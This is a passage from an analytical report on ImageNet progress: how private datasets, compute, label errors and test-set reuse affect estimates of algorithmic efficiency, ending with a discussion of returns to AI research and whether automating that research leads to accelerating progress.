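Google's JFT-300M contains 300 million images from the data behind its image search. An algorithm labeled them using user feedback and the text and links on web pages, according to *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017). About 20% of the labels are wrong. For example, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Pretraining on JFT-300M raised a ResNet-101's ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%, well short of the 82.7% that NASNet reached the same year when trained on ImageNet alone.

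The first record based on a private collection came from Facebook. For *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. Hashtags are poor labels because some, such as #repost, have nothing to do with the picture, and people leave out many that would fit (*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, 2022). Even so, the best network reached 85.4%, 2.7 points above the previous record. Trained on ImageNet alone, the same kind of network stopped improving at about 79.6%, however large it was.

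Google then reached much higher accuracy with JFT-300M by using bigger networks. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, pretrained a ResNet with 928 million parameters on the dataset and reached 87.5%. The images were useful even without their original labels. NoisyStudent and the later Meta Pseudo Labels used one network to label them and trained another on the results. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, moved to JFT-3B, which has nearly 3 billion images, and set a record of 90.45%. Smith and colleagues used a still larger version, JFT-4B, for the convolutional network that reached 90.4%.

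Other models learned from images paired with text. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images with their texts. It collected these pairs with 500,000 web queries and never released them, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). Google trained ALIGN on more than a billion captioned images. CoCa, trained on JFT-3B and ALIGN's images, reached 91.0% in 2022.

| Collection | Images | Labels | Model and accuracy | Same or similar model without it |
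|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFT-300M | 300 million | Automatic, 18,291 categories | ResNet-101 (2017): 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Instagram | 940 million | About 1,500 hashtags | ResNeXt-101 (2018): 85.4% | About 79.6% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | Automatic | BiT-L (2019): 87.5% | 81.3% |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | Automatic | ViT-H/14 (2020): 88.6% | 85.1% (with ImageNet-21k) |
| JFT-300M, labels removed | 300 million | From another network | Meta Pseudo Labels (2021): 90.2% | – |
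| ALIGN | Over 1 billion | Captions | EfficientNet-L2 (2021): 88.6% | – |
| JFT-3B | Nearly 3 billion | Semi-automatic, about 30,000 categories | ViT-G/14 (2021): 90.45% | – |

The figure for Meta Pseudo Labels comes from *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021). ImageNet-21k is the full public ImageNet collection of 14 million images.

### What a count of images leaves out

Outsiders cannot retrain the later record holders the way Hernandez and Brown retrained the early networks. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own study. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) explains that anyone can look at the Instagram images, but researchers can't download them in bulk. Google has not published full details of how it collected JFT-300M.

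Extra data also brought extra compute. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained the same ResNet on three collections, so the architecture can't explain the differences, but the length of training changed too:

| Pretraining collection | Images | Epochs | Images processed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | 90 | 115 million | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | 90 | 1.3 billion | 85.4% |
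| JFT-300M | 300 million | 40 | 12 billion | 87.5% |

The last model trained on about 230 times as many different images as the first and used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. The 6.2-point gain came from both together. Kolesnikov and colleagues also trained on ImageNet-21k with the compute usually used for ImageNet-1k, and got a worse result than from training on ImageNet-1k. The larger dataset helped only when they trained three or ten times longer.

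The gain from JFT-300M also depends on the size of the network. The dataset added 1.7 points to the ResNet-101 of 2017 and 6.2 points to the much larger ResNet of 2019, while a small ResNet-50 could even do worse with JFT-300M than with ImageNet-21k. Sun and colleagues suspected that their 2017 result understated the value of the data, because they had time for only four of about ten planned epochs and had barely tuned their settings. We therefore cannot credit the images with a fixed gain in accuracy.

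Erdil and Besiroglu partly address this problem by including compute and images separately, but a count of images can still mislead, as an experiment by Zhai and colleagues shows. When they switched from JFT-300M to JFT-3B without training for longer, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about one point. For 2021, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also predicts a gain of about one point from ten times as many images. But the improvement was already visible before the model had gone through JFT-300M once. Until that point, no images are repeated in training with either dataset, so the dataset's size can't matter. The early advantage must have come from better or more suitable images and labels, but the formula would attribute it to the number of images.

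The relevance of training data to the test can also matter more than its quantity. Mahajan and colleagues chose about 1,500 hashtags to match ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Networks trained to predict these hashtags did better on ImageNet-1k than networks trained on a broader set of 17,000 hashtags with twice as many images. On a harder test with 9,000 categories, the networks trained on the broader set scored about 7 points higher. Part of the benefit of matching the hashtags was therefore specific to ImageNet-1k.

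Wrong labels did little harm. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced a tenth of the hashtags with random ones, accuracy fell by less than a point, and it fell by about two points when they replaced a quarter. Showing rare hashtags more often during training had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 5 to 6 points with the same pool of images.

Better filtering is also an algorithmic improvement, although it concerns only the data. *DataComp* (2023), a public competition in building datasets of captioned images, starts from a fixed pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Its best filter discarded most of the images, yet training on the rest gave ImageNet accuracy 6.9 points higher than training on the unfiltered pool. An analyst who counts images would credit that gain to algorithms, because the dataset shrank. If a company improves its filter while making its collection ten times larger, the same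 analyst would credit the whole gain to data. The 12–28% that Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to data, for the pairs of models in which data grew, could therefore be too high or too low.

### Test images in the training data

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images is likely to include some of ImageNet's test photographs. Sun and colleagues found that JFT-300M contained near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 11%. ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 890 validation images.

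The duplicates seem to have made little difference. When Sun and colleagues removed them from the test, the model pretrained on JFT-300M scored 79.3% instead of 79.2%, and the one trained only on ImageNet stayed at 77.5%. Kolesnikov and colleagues found 6,470 duplicates with their own method, and removing them raised the score from 87.8% to 87.9%. They also removed the copies from JFT-300M before training their final model, which scored 87.5%. Even if the duplicates caused the whole 0.3-point difference, it is small next to the 6.2 points gained from pretraining.

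In another of the paper's comparisons, the accuracy of the model pretrained on ImageNet-1k rose from 80.3% to 81.3% when only 879 duplicate images were removed from the test set. This is odd because the removal would explain the rise only if the model had got about three-quarters of the duplicates wrong, so the two scores may differ for some other reason.

Mahajan and colleagues checked candidates by eye and found 150 ImageNet validation images duplicated in the Instagram data. Counting all 150 as errors would lower one model's score from 84.2% to 83.9%. Mahajan and colleagues also report that 1.78% of the validation images appear in JFT-300M, but Sun and colleagues gave that figure (890 of 50,000) for validation images that appear in ImageNet's own training set. Zhai and colleagues removed 927,000 images from JFT-3B that nearly matched a training or test image in their evaluation datasets.

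This is good evidence that the records did not come from memorizing test photographs. A collection built from image-search data could still give a model an advantage without containing copies of the test images. ImageNet's organizers also gathered their pictures from search engines, so the collection may resemble the test set in subject and style.

### Vision Transformers with little and much data

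The Vision Transformer is the clearest case of an architecture whose apparent value depends on the training data. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related and that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture, while a Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports the Vision Transformer's accuracy after pretraining on three datasets, and we can compare these results with those of the ResNet that Kolesnikov and colleagues trained on the same three.

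| Pretraining collection | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-152x4 | Best ViT compared with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 77.9% | 76.5% | – | 81.3% | −3.4 points |
| ImageNet-21k | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 85.4% | −0.2 points |
| JFT-300M | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | +0.5 points |

The three Vision Transformers have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. Only two were tested with training on ImageNet-1k, and the larger did worse. The largest of the three clearly outperformed the others only when trained on JFT-300M. ViT-H/14 scores 88.0% here instead of its published 88.6% because the table's results don't use higher image resolution in fine-tuning or parameter averaging.

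A researcher with only ImageNet-1k would have concluded that the new architecture was 3.4 points worse. With ImageNet-21k they would have seen no change, and with JFT-300M a small gain. Going from the ResNet on ImageNet-1k to the best Vision Transformer on JFT-300M gains 6.7 points. If the data changes first, it adds 6.2 points and the architecture adds 0.5. If the architecture changes first, it subtracts 3.4 points and the data then adds 10.1. The architecture's share of the credit, measured by its Shapley value, is the average of +0.5 and −3.4, or about −1.5 points.

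The Vision Transformer went on to set records, but its share is negative here partly because the calculation leaves out compute. Pretraining ViT-H/14 on JFT-300M took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU v3 chips, while the ResNet took 9,900. At equal compute on JFT-300M, the Vision Transformer has a clearer lead. With roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations each, ViT-B/16 reached 84.2% and a ResNet 82.1%. With about a quarter of that compute, the scores were 80.7% and 77.5%, although 0.7 points of that gap came from an optimizer that didn't suit the smaller ResNet.

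Later work showed that better training methods could replace some of the extra data. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) trained a ViT-H on ImageNet-1k alone and reached 85.2%, which was 5.1 points above the best earlier result for that network with labeled training on the same images at the same resolution. The training recipe distorts images by removing color, inverting bright tones or blurring, randomly skips layers, and trains at low resolution, which also prevents overfitting. With this recipe, a ViT-H trained on 1.28 million images matched the accuracy ViT-H/14 had reached in 2020 with the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k.

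So the answer also depends on the year of the comparison. In 2020, moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k seemed to add 6 to 9 points to a Vision Transformer's accuracy. By 2022, a better training recipe could supply much of that gain without any new images. Some of the credit an analyst would have given to data in 2020 reflected the lack of a good method for training on less data.

### Open replacements

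Public datasets now provide much of the benefit that private ones did. For the ResNet in the tables above, ImageNet-21k gives about two-thirds of the gain from JFT-300M (4.1 of 6.2 points) with a twentieth of the images. For ViT-L/16, it gives about four-fifths of the gain. Kolesnikov and colleagues note that researchers had mostly overlooked ImageNet-21k, even though it was public. One likely reason is that it seems useless with the usual amount of training.

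Researchers have also replaced CLIP's private data. One group reconstructed the list of web queries used to collect it, and another trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned images. CLIP-style models can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by comparing each photograph with the category names. This is called zero-shot classification, and it scores lower than fine-tuning. A ViT-L/14 trained on the best public dataset from *DataComp* reached 79.2% zero-shot, 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size with the same training compute. It also used one-ninth of the compute of a larger model trained on LAION.

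Open data has surpassed CLIP's private dataset, but the open collections are not fully independent of it. *Who's in and who's out?* notes that LAION's creators used OpenAI's CLIP model to decide which image-text pairs to keep, and the best *DataComp* dataset relies on the same kind of filter. Some of what CLIP learned from private data therefore influenced which public data was kept.

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of a picture. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* tried this in 2020 and reached 79.9% with ViT-B/16, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pretraining with labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-supervised models have since reached the same plateau on ImageNet as models trained with labels or captions. The test used a linear classifier on top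 of a frozen network, which is stricter than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added more than 2 points for the earlier *DINOv2* (2023).

DINOv3 was trained without labels, but it still relied on private images. Meta has not released the main training collection, which it built from Instagram posts. It also trained on ImageNet-1k's training images. Meta released the trained models, so outsiders can still check the scores. *CanViT* (2026) describes new linear classifiers, built on five of the smaller DINOv3 models, that matched or exceeded the best accuracy Meta had reported on a relabeled version of the ImageNet test.

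Siméoni and colleagues think the best vision models depend most on plenty of good data and compute. They say that two recent models were trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs.

### The best scores with and without extra data

Chen, Liang and colleagues reported the highest score with extra data, 91.1%, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). CoCa scored 0.1 points lower. Without extra data, the best models of 2021 reached about 87%, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. Since then, networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of the same 1.28 million images before training on the labels have reached about 88%.

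The remaining gap of about 3 points is a tenth of the 32-point rise in accuracy since AlexNet. Error fell from 41% to 12% without extra data and to 9% with it, so on a logarithmic scale the extra data accounts for about a fifth of the reduction. Both shares depend on adding the extra data last, after a decade of better methods for training on ImageNet alone. With the methods of 2018, the Instagram images added almost 6 points.

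Even this smaller gap reflects compute as well as data. Touvron and colleagues' standard schedule of 400 epochs on ImageNet-1k processes about half a billion images, compared with CoCa's 33 billion. Training 65 times longer on ImageNet-1k would probably not close the gap, because large networks overfit so few images, but CoCa also needed the extra compute to use its billions of images.

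## Whether the accuracy gains hold on new images

Researchers choose and score their models on the same 50,000 validation images, so part of the rise in accuracy from 60% to 91% could come from fitting those images, or the mistakes in their labels, rather than from real progress. Accounts that divide the rise among compute, data and algorithms would include that part in the algorithms' share.

### How a reused test set can inflate scores

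Every test score includes some luck. If a model labels 76% of photographs of a given kind correctly, its score on 50,000 of them will usually fall within 0.4 points of 76%. A team that tests 1,000 equally accurate models whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only the best score, will overstate that model's accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The exaggeration can grow much larger when researchers use each score to decide what to try next. Suppose a thousand programs answer yes-or-no questions by guessing. A researcher keeps the ones that scored above 50% on the test and combines them by taking their majority answer. The combination does far better than chance on that test, because each program kept is right slightly more than half the time there, but it does no better than chance on new questions. This effect of repeatedly using one test set to make choices is called adaptive overfitting.

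*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the errors in test scores when researchers choose models in advance with the errors when they choose models in response to earlier scores. With n test images and k models, the largest error in any score is of the order of √(log k / n) in the first case and can reach √(k / n) in the second. For 1,000 models and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, these are about 1 point and 14 points respectively. Thousands of papers have used these images, and 14 points is as much as the whole gain from ResNet-50 to the 2021 record.

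Adaptive overfitting should cause recent models to lose the most accuracy on a fresh test set, because they come after more rounds of selection on the original test images. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would have stopped rising years ago while the official scores kept going up.

### A second test set from the same source

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for this pattern with a new set of 10,000 images, now called ImageNetV2. Almost all the original validation images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they searched Flickr again with the same WordNet terms. They took photographs from the year or two after ImageNet's final data release, to avoid choosing from what remained after its organizers had made their selection. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely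 on models trained on ImageNet.

The search returned 208,145 candidate images. At least ten online workers saw each one in a grid of 48 and marked the images that showed the category. The grids also included some original validation images, so Recht and colleagues could calculate the selection frequency, the share of workers who marked an image, for both old and new images. For each category, they then drew ten new images with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. They removed near-duplicates and checked every image by hand before running any model on the set.

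Every model lost accuracy, 11.8 points on average.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet, a later searched design | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

For the best model, top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the two scores followed a straight line:

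new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19, so each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. The most recent models lost the least accuracy. Adaptive overfitting would have produced the opposite pattern. CIFAR-10, which has probably had even more tuning, showed the same result with a steeper slope of 1.69.

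This test would not detect adaptive overfitting that had raised every model's score by the same amount, because old and new models would then drop equally. A further experiment makes that unlikely. Recht and colleagues moved the validation images into the training set, held out 50,000 training images in their place, and retrained ResNet-50. They did this five times with different held-out images. Top-5 accuracy was 92.6% each time, compared with 92.5% on the validation images and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If ResNet-50's design had been fitted to the validation images in particular, it should have done worse on the held-out ones. The check is imperfect because the training images come from a wider range of search engines and researchers also tune their models to the training images.

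### Why the new images were harder

The remaining explanation is that the new photographs are harder. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same candidates. When they kept only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points below that on the original test set. When they took the ten most often selected images in each category, it was 2.1 points above. Across the three new test sets, the choice among correctly labeled photographs could shift accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best models they tested after AlexNet.

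ImageNetV2 and the original images had similar average selection frequencies, 0.73 and 0.71, so the two sets should have been about equally hard. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference in accuracy to noise in the selection frequencies, each of which came from only about ten workers.

Suppose that 8 out of 10 workers mark a Flickr photograph as matching its category. Most search results match their category poorly, so this score is probably high by chance, and a larger group might mark the photograph only 70% of the time. An ImageNet photograph with the same score has already passed the organizers' filter, so its score is probably low by chance, and its true rate might be 85%. Matching new images to old ones by measured rate therefore pairs harder new photographs with easier old ones, even though neither measurement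 is biased by itself.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then estimated the models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 with its images reweighted to have the same true frequencies as the originals. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points when they used the new measurements as they were, and to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, when they used a statistical model to account for the remaining noise.

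The correction also weakens the original finding that each point gained on the old images brings more than a point on the new ones. The slope becomes 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, so it is no longer clear that it exceeds 1. There is still no sign of the losses that adaptive overfitting would cause. Even with a slope of 0.92, the low end of the range, only about 2 of the 26 points gained between AlexNet and PNASNet would disappear. The unexplained 3.6 points may include some adaptive overfitting as well as the effect of any change in how strictly workers judged the pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two.

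### Why so much reuse did so little harm

An explanation from Mania and colleagues is that ImageNet models are so alike that testing another one adds little chance of a high score by luck. Across the 66 models they compared, two models were both right or both wrong about 85% of images on average. If the models had made their mistakes independently, their accuracies would have implied 62%. All 66 were right about 28% of the images, and all were wrong about 5%.

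They also calculated how many models researchers could test before one of the scores was likely to be off by more than a point. Without accounting for similarity between models, the limit is at least 257,397, and accounting for it raises the limit about fourfold. If every model gets a shared set of easy images right and makes independent mistakes on the rest, the limit is around 100 million. Models from architecture search are also very similar, with twenty designs from one search on CIFAR-10 agreeing on 97.5% of images.

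These limits apply to models chosen in advance. When researchers respond to earlier scores, the calculation must also cover every model they would have tried if those scores had been different, and that number grows enormously with each round. Similarity is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Recht and colleagues mention another possible protection, that researchers mostly build on record-setting models and ignore the rest, so they learn much less from the test set than they could. Their experiments don't favor either explanation.

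### Wrong and missing labels

A new test set labeled the same way as the old one can't reveal every problem. ImageNet's organizers gave each photograph only one label. They also had workers judge one proposed label at a time, so a feather boa could pass as a "quill." A few categories are nearly identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses."

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabeled the validation images to allow for this. They collected candidate labels from a varied group of models and kept the original label when all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, they asked five people to judge up to eight candidate labels side by side. A model's answer counts as correct on the new labels, called ReaL, if it matches any label kept for that image. Beyer and colleagues dropped the 3,163 images left with no label.

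The table shows how relabeling changes the gap between early and late models.

| Model | Original labels | ReaL labels | Gain since row above, original | Gain since row above, ReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 62.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| NASNet | 82.6% | 87.6% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| NoisyStudent | 88.4% | 90.6% | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The gain up to ResNet-50 holds in full on the ReaL labels, but the gain after NASNet shrinks by nearly half. Across all the models they tested, Beyer and colleagues report a slope between accuracy on the original labels and accuracy on ReaL of 0.86 for the less accurate half and 0.51 for the more accurate half. BiT-L trails NoisyStudent by 0.8 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on ReaL. The total gain from AlexNet to NoisyStudent is 32.0 points on the original labels and 27.7 on ReaL. However, the proportional fall in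 error is about the same (73% on the original labels and 75% on ReaL), and more of it comes before ResNet-50 on ReaL.

Part of the missing gain came from learning how ImageNet's labels were assigned. Photographs labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are categories too. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time. VGG-16 matches it 60% of the time and NoisyStudent 71%. Models can learn these labeling patterns from the training images, so this isn't adaptive overfitting. Learning them would raise scores on any test set labeled the same way, but is of little use elsewhere.

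Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for outright errors by using a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 suspicious validation images. Online workers rejected the official label, or found a second valid one, for 2,916 images (5.8% of the validation set). Experts then checked a random sample of the unflagged images and found problems with 16%, which puts the total near 20%. That rate is far above the 5 errors in 1,500 that ImageNet's organizers found, partly because it counts photographs with two valid labels.

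Correcting or removing the label errors barely changed the ranking of 34 models, but the ranking almost reversed on the 1,428 images with a clear corrected label. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to reproduce systematic labeling mistakes. However, the comparison favors the ResNets because a ResNet-50 flagged the images and proposed the corrected labels. These images are also only 3% of the test set, and ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 overall only if that share rose to about 9%.

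### Expert review of the last mistakes

Online workers often can't tell similar dog breeds apart, so ReaL has errors of its own. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) tested a Vision Transformer with 3 billion parameters that scores 89.5% on the official labels. It used about 20,000 validation images for which earlier experts had listed all the valid labels. The model was 96.3% accurate on those labels, with 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers researched each one and found that 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%.

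A model with an official error of 10.5% was really wrong about 2% of the time, so roughly four-fifths of its official error came from the labels. ImageNet's training set also contains exact copies of 797 validation images, and every copy has a different label from the matching validation image, which is a further sign of labeling errors.

Late progress also looks larger on the expert labels than on ReaL. Vasudevan and colleagues report 84.8% on the expert labels for a ResNet-50 that scores 76.0% on the official ones. From ResNet-50 to the large Vision Transformer, the gain is 13.5 points on the official labels and about 13 on the expert labels. The panel reviewed only the newer model's mistakes in this detail, which favors that model in the comparison, but its score before the review still implies a gain of about 11.5 points. ReaL may therefore understate late gains, because the best models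 come close to the limit of what its labels can measure.

The panel judged 41% of the remaining mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets get 10 to 25 of them right, and the fine-tuned CoCa gets 42. The set is small and its selection depended on particular models, but CoCa's result suggests that the latest records involved more than learning the quirks of the labels.

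### Photographs unlike ImageNet's

Accuracy on ImageNet-style photographs may still be a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six datasets collected for practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images or pictures from wildlife cameras. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better. For some tasks, varying the training images helped even when a newer architecture didn't.

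Recht and colleagues summarize earlier work by Kornblith and others, which found that better ImageNet models usually did better on other datasets after retraining. Fang and colleagues distinguish datasets collected for practical work from benchmarks that researchers assemble from the web to compare models. Web photographs resemble ImageNet's, so a method that helps with one is likely to help with the other.

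The models in this test run from AlexNet to about NASNet, so the ImageNet gains are best confirmed for those years. The gains are real, but they are in recognizing objects in web photographs. An efficiency doubling time measured on ImageNet shouldn't be assumed to hold for image recognition in general.

### Effect on the accounts of progress

The large accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 has little effect on estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If two networks that Hernandez and Brown matched on accuracy both lose 12 points on harder photographs, their accuracies still match and the ratio of their compute is unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time is a ratio between the effects of date and compute, and a harder test set would tend to change both.

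The estimates would be wrong if newer models systematically got higher official scores than older models of the same real accuracy. The differences seem small. NASNet and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images are within 0.1 points of each other on the original labels, and the ResNeXt leads by 0.6 points on the ReaL labels.

How secure the gains are depends on the period:

- **Up to about 76%, ResNet-50's level:** the gains hold on new images and on both sets of new labels. This range includes the AlexNet target behind the 44-fold efficiency gain.
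- **From 76% to 83%:** the gains hold on new images, but ReaL reduces them by about three-tenths.
- **Above 83%:** Recht and colleagues tested no models in this range. ReaL cuts the gain roughly in half, while expert labels leave most of it in place.

If ReaL is accurate, more of the decade's progress came in the early years, when algorithms contributed the larger share. The period before ResNet-50 would account for 72% of the gain up to NoisyStudent instead of 62%. If algorithms contributed 65% of the early progress and 35% of the later progress, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, this would raise their overall share by only about three percentage points, much less than the uncertainty in those estimates.

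Label errors matter most when researchers convert high accuracy into compute. Scaling laws relate compute to the proportion by which error falls, and at high accuracy, most of the official error comes from the labels. Vasudevan and colleagues also reviewed Greedy Soups, a model that averages the parameters of several fine-tuned networks. Its official error was 9.1%, which is 13% lower than the large Vision Transformer's 10.5%, but it made 249 real mistakes, which is 34% fewer than the Vision Transformer's 378. With the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, the 13% reduction is equivalent to using 2.6 times as much compute, and the 34% reduction to using 16 times as much.

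The next table shows the compute equivalent of half a point of accuracy at different accuracy levels, using the same exponent. The last column assumes that faulty and missing labels add a constant 8 points to the official error, about what the expert review implies.

| Official accuracy | Compute for half a point more, ignoring label errors | Compute for half a point more, with 8 points of label error |
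|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.09 times | 1.11 times |
| 80% | 1.18 times | 1.33 times |
| 88% | 1.33 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 1.41 times | 6.8 times |

The 8 points are not a fixed minimum, because models can learn which of several valid labels is likely to be the official one. The table shows why a small scoring error that is harmless at AlexNet's accuracy is serious near 90%. At that level, half a point gained through luck or by guessing the official label could look like a nearly sevenfold gain in efficiency. A real improvement could also look trivial because the official labels hide most of it.

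Erdil and Besiroglu's formula doesn't account for label errors and lets accuracy approach 100%. If wrong labels keep official scores from rising much above 92%, the best models' scores will level off, and the fit will understate the effects of compute, data or better methods. This error would most affect estimates for the highest accuracy levels, such as the 20-day halving time at 88%.

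## From efficiency doubling times to returns to research

An efficiency doubling time measures how fast algorithms improved, but not how much work the improvement took. Suppose efficiency on ImageNet doubled every nine months. If the number of researchers stayed the same, each doubling took the same amount of work, but if that number also doubled every nine months, each doubling took twice as much work as the one before. Returns to research, r, are the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research input, so r equals 1 when both double every nine months.

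Forecasters want to know r because AI systems may take over AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips do more research, which could produce still better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra named the two possible outcomes "foom," in which progress keeps speeding up, and "fizzle," in which it slows down because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than research capacity. Estimating r requires efficiency measurements that span many years, and image classification is one of the few fields that have them.

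### Why the threshold is 1

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two systems, which write two papers a month. Which outcome follows depends on how many papers later doublings take.

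| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 (three times as many each time) | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 (twice as many) | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 (one and a half times as many) | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Research capacity doubles each time efficiency doubles. If each doubling of efficiency takes k times as much research as the last, the returns to research, r, are 1 / log₂ k, and each doubling takes k/2 times as long. Progress therefore slows if k is more than 2 and speeds up if k is less than 2.

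In the bottom row, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to only eight months, after which efficiency would be infinite, which is impossible for a real system. Forethought expects r to fall toward zero as software approaches physical limits, but is unsure how far away those limits are.

Progress that eventually slows down can still be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in under a year before progress became much slower.

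### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates of r use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain growth in the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

- A is efficiency, such as the algorithmic efficiency of image classifiers.
- I is research input, such as the number of researchers.
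- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- β measures how much harder improvements become to find. With the same research input, doubling A divides its growth rate by 2^β.
- λ measures how much extra research helps at a given moment. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.

Now suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, while I^λ grows at the rate λ × g_I. The two must cancel out:

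β × g_A = λ × g_I, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

So in steady growth, r is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

The same law shows why 1 is the threshold. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input is proportional to efficiency, or I = c × A. Substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

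As efficiency improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1), falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal.

Forethought defines r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The two definitions give the same value when research grows at a steady rate, because cumulative research then doubles as often as yearly research does.

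The threshold depends on what else is growing. Epoch AI points out that holding the chips fixed is a conservative assumption, since more chips would add to research input. Erdil and colleagues model research input as growing with the economy's stock of capital, and find that growth accelerates if r is above 1 − α, where α is capital's exponent in production. If α is a third, a common assumption, an r of 0.67 would be enough.

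The threshold also applies specifically to the efficiency of running AI systems, because a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers only if each one takes less computation. The ImageNet doubling times of nine and 16 months are for training a classifier, not running it. Epoch AI therefore warns that r = 1 does not have its full meaning for the vision estimate. More efficient training can still help, because developers can use the computation saved to train larger and more capable systems.

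### Dividing the growth rates for ImageNet

A steady growth rate equals the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, divided by the doubling time in years. Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months, from their fit to published results, gives

g_A = 0.693 / 0.75 = 0.92 a year

and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, from retraining old networks, gives

g_A = 0.693 / 1.33 = 0.52 a year

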